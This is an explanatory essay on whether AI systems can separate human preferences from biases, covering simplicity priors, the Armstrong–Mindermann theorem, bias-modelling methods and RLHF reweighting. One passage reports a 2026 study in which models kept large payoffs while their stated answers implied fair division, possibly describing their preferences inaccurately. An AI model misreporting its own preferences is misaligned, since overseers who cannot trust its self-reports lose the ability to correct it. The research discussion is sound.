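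The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 shows that the models mispredict people, but it is less clear that it shows people are irrational. Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $11 gives up 50 cents of expected value, but they may simply dislike risk, in which case the choice is right for them. The choice counts as a mistake only if the modeler assigns the dislike of risk to the planner rather than the reward function. The title's claim that people are assumed to be "more rational than we really are" depends on that assignment.

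In the second half of the study, models had to infer preferences from choices. Psychologists had already shown people 47 choices in which someone picks one set of objects over others, and asked them how much the chooser liked each object. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. People depart from the rational rule when they choose for themselves but assume something close to it when they interpret others, and the models make the same assumption. This supports the philosophers' account of how interpretation works, and Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that people agree about each other because they share normative assumptions. But human judges would approve of GPT-4o's inferences about other people almost every time, even when both were making the same error, so asking people whether an inference looks right is a weak check on a near-rationality assumption.

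Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later studies have mostly examined how models choose for themselves rather than what they expect of people. Their results differ. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning pushes models towards the option of highest value, with little loss aversion and no distortion of probabilities. But *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), despite its title, found that every model it tested distorted probabilities more than its human participants did. Bini and colleagues (2026) gave models a large set of experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human on tasks about preferences, but on tasks about beliefs the most advanced models were frequently rational.

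Joint bias learning has now been applied to language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences and how imperfectly they pursue them, using their answers to direct questions and their play in games with money at stake. Estimating the two together did better on most measures than assuming optimal planning, but it did not uniquely separate preferences from imperfect decision-making. In the final round of each game, with nothing left to plan for, the models' choices earned them more than their stated preferences predicted. In a game about contributing to a common good, the models Muse and Qwen kept a large payoff for themselves and left their partners with little, although their answers had implied a more balanced division. They may care about fairness and play badly, or care about money and describe their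 preferences inaccurately. Assuming that they are close to rational in their play, rather than in their answers, favours the second reading.

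## The case for trusting the simplest explanation

Assuming that people are close to rational means taking a view about people, whereas preferring the simplest explanation seems more neutral because scientists do the same when they study planets or diseases. If simplicity were enough to pick out the sensible planner-reward pair, the normative assumption would just be good scientific practice. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong says he initially thought simplicity might help, then argues that it does not. His argument combines a proof with a conjecture, and most of the disagreement is about the conjecture.

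### How short programs make learning possible

The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million, because no program can do much better than contain the whole record. If K(x) is the complexity of an explanation x, a simplicity prior gives it the probability

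P(x) ∝ 2^(−K(x))

so each extra bit halves the probability.

Suppose the television viewer watches television for four evenings, exercises on the fifth, and has repeated this cycle for 100 evenings. If every possible sequence of evenings is equally likely, then all 32 ways of spending the next five evenings are still equally likely, and the record doesn't help predict them. No-free-lunch theorems generalize this result by showing that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible worlds. A simplicity prior removes the difficulty by making shorter programs more likely. "Repeat the cycle" is a short program. "Repeat the cycle for 100 evenings, then do the opposite" has to contain the number 100, which takes about seven bits and makes it 128 times less likely, before counting the instruction to switch.

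In the example, simplicity helps to predict evenings that nobody has seen yet. The same remedy may not work for Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour, although this is also a no-free-lunch result. The observer in the theorem already knows what the viewer would do in every situation, and lacks only a way to divide that behaviour into wants and mistakes.

### What the proofs establish

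Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, set out to show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. The argument uses four basic operations, each of which takes a line or two of code:

- Run a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
- Wrap a policy in an indifferent planner and add a reward of zero.
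- Turn a policy into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, and add a greedy planner.
- Put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.

A computer language is "c-reasonable" if none of these operations adds more than c bits. The condition excludes eccentric languages in which, say, a minus sign takes a million bits.

Let m be the complexity of the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. Running that pair produces the policy, so the policy's complexity is at most m + c. Wrapping the policy produces the indifferent pair or the greedy pair, each with complexity at most m + 2c. Negating the greedy pair produces the anti-greedy pair, with complexity at most m + 3c. In a reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest explanation of the behaviour, which is Proposition 7.

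How close depends on c. A NeurIPS referee for Armstrong and Mindermann objected that c could be large, since one constant has to cover every operation, and asked for an upper limit. Even if c is only 10, the indifferent pair may be 20 bits longer than the simplest pair, which could make the simplest 2^20, or about a million, times as probable under the prior. So Proposition 7 does not show that a simplicity prior would favour a degenerate pair. The indifferent pair could have negligible probability compared with the sensible pair if the sensible pair happens to be the simplest, but the reverse is true if the sensible pair is 100 bits longer than the indifferent one.

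Proposition 8 compares the sensible pair with its double negation, such as the contrary television viewer, so it does not depend on which pair is simplest. Since negation is one of the basic operations, the two differ in complexity by at most c bits. If negation adds k bits, the prior odds are 2^k to 1 for the sensible pair. With k = 5, that is 32 to 1, or 97% against 3% if there are no other candidates.

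The odds stay at 32 to 1 after any number of evenings, because the two pairs predict exactly the same behaviour. An assistant might reasonably act on odds like that, but they come from the length of a minus sign in a particular computer language and have nothing to do with the viewer. Shah (2018) sums up the whole result in *Alignment Newsletter #31* by saying that a Kolmogorov prior "barely helps".

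### Other measures of simplicity

The problem may be that simplicity is measured only by program length. The greedy pair is short but computationally inefficient. To find the action with the highest reward, its planner checks each action in turn, and each check runs the person's whole policy to see whether they would take that action. A prior that also penalises running time might therefore reject the pair.

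Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the program's length and one that adds only its logarithm. Neither affects the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy does. For the greedy pair, they let the planner read the reward function's source code and check whether it has the form "1 if this is what the policy would do, 0 otherwise". If it does, the planner extracts the policy and runs it once. They only sketch this proof (their Proposition 10), and it requires planners that can read code. This trick is hardly necessary under the logarithmic measure, because with five possible actions, running the policy five times adds only log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

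Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are both about as simple as possible. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the two parts should be comparably complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a pair in which a simple rule divides all situations into two groups, with an indifferent planner for one group and a greedy planner for the other. The two parts would be comparably complex, but the pair would still contain no information about what the person wants.

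A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed looking for a simple reward function and a planner that is effective at pursuing it. The commenter then noticed that this method tends to mistake simple by-products of behaviour, such as increasing entropy, for goals. Nearly everything people do increases entropy, so they appear very effective at pursuing it. In another reply, someone asked what would happen if human actions were making the future worse than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands. A system that assumed people were effective would conclude that they wanted the worse future.

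A couple of bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, so Armstrong is not greatly worried about them, but he expects other bad pairs that are almost as simple to take their place. Each exclusion needs more information, and a designer who supplies enough of it has in effect written out the sensible pair by hand.

### Is the sensible pair longer?

That expectation depends on the sensible pair being much longer than its rivals, which neither proposition shows. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture separately (Conjecture 9) that, in a reasonable language, a pair that captures human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong is not among the simplest pairs that fit.

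Their argument is that such a pair contains extra information. For any pair, one can calculate how much immediate reward the person gives up in each situation s:

B(s) = R(s, the action taken) − the highest R(s, a) for any action a

For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is 0 everywhere. For the anti-greedy pair it is −1 everywhere. For the sensible pair it varies from one situation to the next. In the case of the present-biased viewer, for whom exercise is worth −2.5 now and 3 later, B is 0 on television evenings and −2.5 on gym evenings. (B is therefore not a measure of mistakes, since exercising was the better choice. It also picks up sensible long-term planning, and Armstrong and Mindermann intend it to capture only part of the structure that the degenerate pairs lack.)

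The sensible pair produces both the policy and the complicated function B, so it must be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both. If adding B to the policy takes more than 5c extra bits, the sensible pair is more complex than all three degenerate ones. The proof covers this implication but not the premise that B adds that many bits. The same NeurIPS referee called the premise strong and unjustified and thought the 5 looked contrived, but later accepted the authors' explanation of why B should be complex and raised the paper's score.

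Armstrong illustrates the extra information with an auction in *toy model of preference bias and extra information*. Someone bids for chocolate under rules that reward honest bids. The auctioneer calls out 60 or 0 at random, then offers either milk chocolate, described as sweet, or dark chocolate, described as sour. The person bids €50 for milk after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate they bid €40 and €20. At least six people would bid this way:

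| Biases | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| None | Milk chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a price near the number just called |
| Drawn towards the number called | Milk chocolate |
| Swayed by the words "sweet" and "sour" | Dark chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a nearby price |
| Both of these biases | Dark chocolate |
| None | Dark chocolate, but any chocolate tastes better if described as sweet; also the pleasure of naming a nearby price |
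| Drawn towards the number called | Dark chocolate, but any chocolate tastes better if described as sweet |

Choosing among six possibilities takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information, and the bids provide none of it. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the general claim that human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behaviour does, even if the observer knows how the person would behave in every situation.

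Armstrong thinks intuitions about simplicity are unreliable, including the feeling most readers will have that the second person is the simplest of the six. "Thor did it" sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations because people can easily imagine an angry man, but a program that simulated Thor would be far longer than one that simulated the equations. Human psychology is misleadingly familiar in the same way. "Drawn towards the number called" may seem short because the reader already knows a great deal about people.

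### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown the sensible pair to be complex, but not that it was more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is so complex that any program that reproduces it will be long. Perhaps the shortest such program runs a sensible planner on a sensible reward function, which Kokotajlo called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. If it is true, every degenerate pair is slightly longer than the sensible one, because the shortest way to write the policy inside a degenerate pair is to write out the sensible pair and add code around it. A search from the shortest program upwards would therefore reach the sensible pair first. Proposition 7 is compatible with this.

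The idea is plausible for the simulated people in Shah and colleagues' experiments, who moved around grids of 196 squares with five possible actions. A table of their moves would take up to 196 × log₂ 5, or 455 bits per grid. Listing the seven squares that carried rewards takes about 53 bits, and if each reward's value takes 8 bits, the total is about 110. Over 8,000 grids, the saving comes to more than 2.7 million bits, which is more than enough to offset the length of a program that plans badly in some specific way. Savings like this are among the reasons for using inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does.

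Kokotajlo also objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and this division has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law stating that all of history then occurs. Or the initial conditions could contain the whole of history, with laws that do nothing. Each version can be almost as short as the best physical theory, because it can use that theory to specify the history. The true laws also contain information that the history does not, such as what would have happened if things had gone differently, and physicists have not yet found them all. If these considerations showed that simplicity could not identify human preferences, they would also show that it could not identify the laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept.

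Rohin Shah, who had led the experiments on learning biases, replied that physicists can make predictions without dividing events correctly into laws and conditions, and that an observer can predict a person without separating their wants from their mistakes. Separating wants from mistakes matters only to someone who wants to do more than predict. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong similarly notes that Dennett attributes desires to people in order to predict their actions, whereas Armstrong wants to know their preferences in order to satisfy them.

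Kokotajlo pointed out that scientists, too, do more than predict. They ask, for example, whether anyone would have launched missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. The theory with a void and a single law implies that publishing the codes would have been harmless, because under it changing the initial conditions changes nothing. Shah accepted that a pure simplicity prior might well fail at such questions, but still thought the problem was less serious for physics. He thought there probably are simple laws that hold whatever the initial conditions, whereas he would be "astonished" if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they did.

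Another participant gave a more specific reason for treating the cases differently. The laws of physics act on a new state of the world at every moment, so the history of the universe contains an enormous number of examples of what they do. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, but each person supplies only one policy, without a visible reward function. To learn what the planner does, an observer would have to see the policies it produces from several known reward functions. Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1 has such examples, but only because the researchers give it the demonstrators' reward functions for 7,000 of its tasks.

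### The argument over extra information

Armstrong defended the conjecture with an analogy about compressed files. Suppose two files are each as small as possible. One unzips into a picture of the person's behaviour and another picture that is almost blank. The other unzips into the same picture of behaviour and an intricate picture of the person's biases. The second file has to be larger unless the picture of behaviour already determines the intricate one.

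Kokotajlo replied that this argument assumed its conclusion. If the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the behaviour, then compressing the behaviour already produces that pair, and the biases require no extra information. He added that a file contains instructions for unzipping it, while a planner-reward pair does not specify which calculations to perform on it. Some calculation can always extract further facts from a description. "Twenty 9s" is shorter than the number written out and also contains the spelling of "twenty", but that does not make it more complex than the number.

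Both sides were arguing about how many more bits someone would need to work out a person's biases after finding the shortest description of their behaviour. Kokotajlo's hypothesis could still be right if the answer is almost none, while the conjecture is true if the answer is thousands. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get from behaviour to biases, but said that the failure to find one was evidence against it. This is fair, but the evidence is weak, because nobody has found the shortest description of a person's behaviour either, and no general procedure can identify the shortest program for an arbitrary object.

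Shah also argued that behaviour has so many possible decompositions of roughly the same complexity as the right one that the right one is very unlikely to be the simplest. Kokotajlo answered that one can add a pointless twist to any theory, and the twisted versions do not overwhelm the original. The arithmetic supports him, because there are only 32 possible five-bit additions to a program and each makes it 32 times less likely. Even if all 32 produced a rival, their combined probability would only equal the original's. But this limits only rivals made by modifying the sensible pair, not programs that reproduce human behaviour in some unrelated way, for instance by simulating neurons. Shah's remark about reward functions in the head suggests that such programs may well be shorter.

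Kokotajlo did not believe his hypothesis. He thought a better theory of the brain would describe behaviour in new terms, with many components and no obvious boundary between planner and reward. People would then have to debate which components a machine should respect and which it should try to improve on. Armstrong describes a very simple agent that already has this problem. Its complete program is to press one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then press a second button until the observer presses the switch again, and so on. The agent might value the first button and have its wishes overridden by the switch, or it might value the second and be freed by the switch to press it, or the switch might change which button it enjoys. The shortest program contains no reward function, so finding that program does not settle which interpretation is right.

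### What simplicity can find

A preference for simplicity can still help, because it penalises explanations that need a separate taste for every oddity. Suppose the television viewer neglects later benefits in twenty areas of life, including saving, flossing and answering letters. Stating the multiplier of 0.371 to three decimal places takes about 10 bits, while explaining the same conduct with twenty unrelated adjustments to the viewer's tastes would take about 200. The prior therefore favours the single multiplier by about 2^190 to 1, so a learner using this prior would certainly detect a systematic pattern.

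It would not identify this as a bias, because the number takes 10 bits whether it belongs to the planner or the reward function. Any difference in length would come from how the language expresses the two, as with the minus sign.

Kokotajlo offered a case in which simplicity does seem to reveal what someone wants. A man gives little to charity, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective causes. He may care about the poor and have a separate excuse for each of these facts, or he may want other people to think he cares, which explains all three. Most people would accept the simpler explanation, and they would probably be right. But a rule that penalises an explanation for each failing it includes would also count against the true explanation of someone who does care about the poor but is forgetful, easily embarrassed and bad at research. Each bias makes an explanation longer, so a system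 that relies on simplicity will miss any bias that doesn't explain enough behaviour to justify the added length.

### Simplicity inside a neural network

Joint bias learning assumes simplicity even when nobody lists it as an assumption. Shah and colleagues' method uses one neural network for every task, which Shah described to Filan as "kind of like a simplicity prior" over the planner. He did not think any method could do without one. Learning anything from the past requires discounting possibilities such as an invisible god turning off the sun tomorrow.

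This is a good defence of simplicity as a basis for prediction, and the experiments support it. Without the optimal start, a preference for simple planners was almost the only thing guiding the network, which predicted behaviour well but learned nothing useful about rewards. This is the closest the study comes to testing simplicity alone. It suggests that the kind of simplicity engineers get by default does not identify rewards, but it does not refute Kokotajlo's hypothesis, because training a small network is very different from searching for the shortest program.

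Engineers often discourage complicated networks by penalising the sum of the squares of the weights, a form of regularisation. Suppose a planning network begins by multiplying each reward by a weight of 0.7. Changing the weight to −0.7 and reversing the sign of every reward leaves the product the same, so the network behaves exactly as before. The penalty is also unchanged, because 0.7 and −0.7 have the same square. Negation adds nothing to the penalty, so k is zero and the odds between the sensible pair and its opposite are 1 to 1. Filan's suggestion of penalising the distance from an optimal planner's weights would distinguish between them, but only because it measures distance from rationality instead of complexity.

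In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Shah calls the proof suggestive but cautions that it concerns Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every form of regularisation. His caution is reasonable because the penalty in the example is one technique among many, and researchers disagree about what kind of simplicity neural networks favour.

A simplicity prior would probably do much better if it measured length in a language that already contained human concepts. Armstrong accepts that dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes is simple given a human understanding of other minds, which is why it feels simple to people. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible pair is exceptionally short in some languages, and that simplicity helps once a designer has supplied some normative assumptions. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that, for a system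 that understood human concepts, it might be enough to point to a collection of psychology research and say that it is roughly true.

Language models may already be systems of this kind. GPT-4o interpreted other people's choices almost exactly as human judges did, so it must have absorbed many of the concepts those judges use. For such a model, the sensible pair might well be the shortest explanation of the television viewer's behavior. But it would be short because the people who wrote the training text had already decided which behavior to call laziness and which to call relaxation.

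## The case for listing the possible biases in advance

Psychologists have documented particular biases for decades, and they can describe many of them with formulas that have only one or two adjustable numbers. A designer can put these formulas into a bias family and estimate the numbers together with the reward function. This family excludes contrary people and indifferent planners, so the designer can use the data to choose among explanations that psychologists take seriously.

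Particular biases leave particular patterns in behaviour, so data can help identify them. Someone who loves television and someone who gives in to the temptation to watch it may both stay in on four evenings out of five, but only the second is likely to pay for a gym membership and not use it. A model that treats all errors as random cannot represent this difference. It would also infer that a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit values smoking highly, and would still predict their behaviour very well.

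### Alice, Beth and the donut store

The smoker example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), which presents a method that considers two ways people depart from optimal choice. They may have false beliefs, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, as in the gym example. The model multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting.

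The people in the model may be naive or sophisticated about temptation, like two of Shah and colleagues' demonstrators. Alice and Beth live in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and a donut store. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes the donut store and she stops to eat there. Beth is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

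In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose donuts are worth 10 at first and −8 afterwards, and the café is worth 0 at first and 6 afterwards. With k = 1, Alice's walk looks like this:

| | Donut store | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Total without discounting | 2 | 6 |
| At the start, 3 steps from the store and 4 from the café | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 6/6 = 1.0 |
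| Two steps later | 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.3 | 6/4 = 1.5 |

The method works backwards from walks like this one. It describes a person by what they believe (for instance, about which restaurants are open), what they value, whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of discounting, how steeply they discount, and how random their choices are. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

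Evans and colleagues used a uniform prior over a limited range of values. The range for b, the parameter in the Boltzmann formula that measures randomness, starts at zero, so it excludes people who tend to choose the options they value less.

One walk by Alice is informative because it leaves two explanations, that she chooses very erratically or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the donuts, because she set out for it, but not strongly enough to walk past the donut store. When Evans and colleagues gave the model three walks, two ending at the donut store and one at the café, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred the donut store and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 depended partly on the prior and rose when they made very random behaviour less likely in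 advance.

They then compared the model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above time inconsistency, both in their explanations and in the model. In the third, 50 people saw the three walks and 27 of them (54%) inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model's 0.59, but fifty coin tosses produce at least 27 heads about a third of the time.

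The first experiment is better evidence that people explain each other's behaviour by temptation. But it can only show that the model's assumptions match its judges', and Evans and colleagues themselves say that the field needs some standard other than human judgement. Their own standard, in the first row of the table, defines what Alice prefers as the option with the higher undiscounted total. They could not have learned that definition from her walk.

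### How economists separate beliefs, patience and tastes

Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models divide behaviour among three causes: what people want, how much they discount the future, and what they believe will happen. The present-biased television viewer, who multiplies the later benefit of exercise by 0.371, shows why this is hard. The 0.371 could just as well be a probability. A viewer who did not discount at all, but thought exercise had only a 37.1% chance of doing them any good, would behave in exactly the same way. An economist's estimate therefore depends on what they hold fixed:

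| What the economist holds fixed | What the estimate then shows |
|---|---|
| Exercise costs 2.5 and brings 3 later; the viewer knows this | An impatient viewer, who multiplies later benefits by 0.371 |
| Exercise costs 2.5 and brings 3 later; the viewer does not discount | A pessimistic viewer, who gives exercise a 37.1% chance of working |
| Exercise brings 3 later; the viewer knows this and multiplies later benefits by 0.95 | A viewer who dislikes exercise, which costs them 4.24 now |

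All three viewers watch television on 80% of evenings, but the pessimist needs information, the impatient viewer may need a commitment device, and the third may need no help.

For a person choosing between two actions in each of 10 situations, Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in the rewards, beliefs and discounting behind the person's policy, while the policy itself contains only 10 independent numbers. Economists close this gap with three kinds of assumption. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the economist can estimate from data. They often choose the discount factor in advance, although the data can determine it under certain restrictions on rewards. And they either give the reward function a formula with few unknowns or assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every situation.

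Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. They illustrate this with an estimate that works for anyone. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of that action's share of the person's choices. For the television viewer, this gives −0.22 for television and −1.61 for exercise. The difference is again 1.39, and under these rewards the viewer is choosing optimally. The estimate is close to the greedy degenerate pair, in which people want to do whatever they do.

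In some settings an economist can be confident about what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This let the researchers infer players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves, and they attributed suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Few people would dispute that professionals want to win, so it is fair to call those beliefs distorted.

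The assumption is more doubtful in another of their examples, a study of people who read fiction in paid instalments. Lee, Sudhir and Wang gave stopping a value of zero as the anchor and estimated how much readers valued each further episode. They found that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes. In this model, a reader who can't stop and regrets it the next morning would look like a reader who loves the story.

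The best argument for these models is that they sometimes predict the results of experiments. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model fitted to a control group accurately forecast how a treatment group would behave. Experiments can also separate some of the causes in the table. If a campaign changes only people's beliefs, convincing them that exercise works, the pessimist will go to the gym more often but the impatient viewer will not. But no campaign would show whether the viewer's impatience is a fault. That question seldom comes up with these models because they assume that people optimise, and Rawat and Rust note that there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't.

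### Giving suspect feedback less weight

Developers of language models could use a list of biases to decide which human feedback to trust. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published a method for this in May 2026. Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally uses a single value of b for every comparison a rater makes. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own value:

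b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply b falls as D rises past θ. In the larger test, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so b was 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.3 and 0.05 for a choice with D = 0.5.

The estimate depends on the rater's answer as well as on the question. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who chooses the first answer keeps a high b, while one who chooses the second gets a low b.

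Horter and colleagues used two existing sets of questions designed to elicit biases. The BRU dataset has 205 questions on eight biases. CogBias has 30,000 tests of 30 biases. They used 29,000 of these, leaving out stereotyping because they regard it as a social bias. For each question, they paired the unbiased answer with a biased one and, without using human raters, marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

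| | Unbiased answers on CogBias | Unbiased answers on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a fixed b | about 1.8% | 9–10% |
| Trained with a separate b for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, the model gave the unbiased answer on 42.4% of the CogBias tests. The BRU result is less certain because only 21 questions were left for testing.

Changing the fixed b between 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 made no difference, because a single b only scales the reward and cannot change which answer scores higher. With separate values of b, three biased labels at 0.05 each have a combined weight of about 0.15, against 0.95 for the single unbiased label, so the unbiased answer scores higher.

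The method therefore depends heavily on the judge, the language model that estimates D. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed b. For the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. On CogBias the judge was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and for some biases it consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this by checking the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversing its scores where necessary. "Wrong" here means contrary to the dataset's answer key, so the people who wrote the key ultimately decided what counted as a bias.

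Horter and colleagues openly assume that "people hold true preferences that may be obscured in their expressed preferences". They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. In defence, they argue that they reinterpret people's stated preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that human choices are less rational.

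A rater's beliefs can also make their choices misleading. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a long one well away from it. The short route is better if the car drives perfectly, and the long one is better if it doesn't. A rater who prefers the long route may be cautious by nature or may doubt the car's abilities. If the developers assume that raters expect perfect driving, they will mistake such doubt for a preference for longer routes.

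To test whether such beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster and a more careful drive, with 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crashes chose careful driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

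Dandekar and colleagues' model adds the rater's beliefs to the things a method might estimate, and it defines the ideal belief as the one that leads raters to give the feedback that produces the best-performing agent. This belief is usually accurate, but not always. In a simulated grid with cliffs, one agent made a random move 10% of the time. It earned an average score of 3.11 when the simulated rater thought it never made random moves, and only 1.47 when the rater knew the truth. Dandekar and colleagues could calculate these scores because they had written the true reward function themselves. Someone still trying to learn that function could not use the scores to decide which of a rater's beliefs were mistakes.

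### One refusal, two readings

All these methods sort their adjustable numbers into errors and tastes before they see any data. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, shows how much depends on the sorting. Suppose someone turns down a coin flip that would win them $110 or lose them $100. Its expected value is

½ × 110 − ½ × 100 = +5

If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, the flip is worth

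½ × 110 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = −57.5

If the 2.25 belongs to the planner, the person wants money and their fear of losing has cost them $5 on average, so a helpful assistant should take the bet for them. If it belongs to the reward function, losing $100 really is that bad for them, and taking the bet would harm them.

With more data, an experimenter could measure the 2.25 very well by raising the prize until the person accepted, which would happen at $225. Data could also rule out some other explanations. Suppose the person cares about percentage changes in their wealth and has only $1,000. Winning multiplies their wealth by 1.11 and losing multiplies it by 0.9. Since 1.11 × 0.9 = 0.999, a win followed by a loss would leave them slightly poorer. They should therefore refuse the flip, even though they give losses no special weight. With $10,000, the factors are 1.011 and 0.99, whose product is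 more than 1, so the same person should accept. If people go on refusing as they get richer, loss aversion becomes the better explanation.

A bias family is good at distinguishing a fear of losses from an ordinary dislike of risk and estimating how strong each one is. But the person would accept and refuse the same bets whether or not the fear of losses is a mistake.

### Whether experts can draw the line

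Horter and colleagues give the natural reply, that psychologists and economists already know which patterns are mistakes. For some biases this is convincing. Whatever a person's tastes, Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The same goes for anchoring, where an irrelevant number sways an estimate. A doctor who fixes on a diagnosis of asthma and overlooks heart failure has also made an error. In such cases the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and experts can check it.

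The reply is weaker for attitudes to losses. The CogBias test for loss aversion, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), offers a sure gain, say $100, or a coin flip that either wins some multiple of $100 or loses $100. Anyone who consistently takes the sure gain counts as biased. Malberg and colleagues state that the flip is more profitable on average because the multiple is greater than 2, but it would have to be greater than 3. With a multiple of 2.5, the flip is worth (250 − 100)/2 = $75 on average, less than the sure $100. Even with a multiple above 3, someone might refuse the flip because they dislike risk, without giving any extra weight to losses. Horter and colleagues trained their model to give "unbiased" answers on these tests, among others.

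Other researchers classify loss aversion differently. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) treats turning down a bet with a positive expected value as the biased response and accepting it as the "normative" one. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) lists loss aversion under "risk preferences". *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which takes most of its biases from CogBias, describes anchoring as a reasoning error but loss aversion as a "decision-making heuristic". These labels are partly a matter of convenience, and their authors may not have meant much by them. But a method that used this literature to learn which biases are errors and which are preferences would get different answers from different papers.

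Reck and Seibold (2021), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, study people who judge outcomes against a reference point and give extra weight to falling short of it. They leave open whether this is a bias or a genuine preference, calling the question a "central normative ambiguity". The version published in the *American Economic Journal*, Reck and Seibold (2026), gives formulas for a policy's welfare effects that combine quantities economists can estimate with normative judgements the user has to supply.

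They apply the formulas to German workers, whose retirement decisions show this kind of dependence on a reference point. By these formulas, small increases in the normal retirement age are beneficial, but the effects of paying people to retire later are ambiguous. A worker may feel that every year of work after the normal age is a loss. If that feeling counts toward their welfare, a payment that persuades them to stay has to make up for it. If the feeling is a bias, the extra years harm them much less than they think. Experts can agree on all the facts about this worker and still disagree about whether the payment made the worker better off.

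There is more agreement about risk. Economists generally treat a dislike of risk as a taste, like a dislike of spicy food, rather than a mistake. A rule that scores people by expected value alone would instead count the person with $1,000 as biased for refusing the coin flip.

Experts also disagree about attitudes to time. Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models usually treat a constant rate of discounting as part of what a person wants. But in Evans and colleagues' family of models, the only people free of bias do not discount at all, and no one is steadily impatient without ever changing their mind. Many economists would treat the television viewer's 0.371 as an ordinary discount factor, while Evans and colleagues would treat it as a hyperbolic bias with k at about 1.7. The two formulas fit equally well when only one delay is observed.

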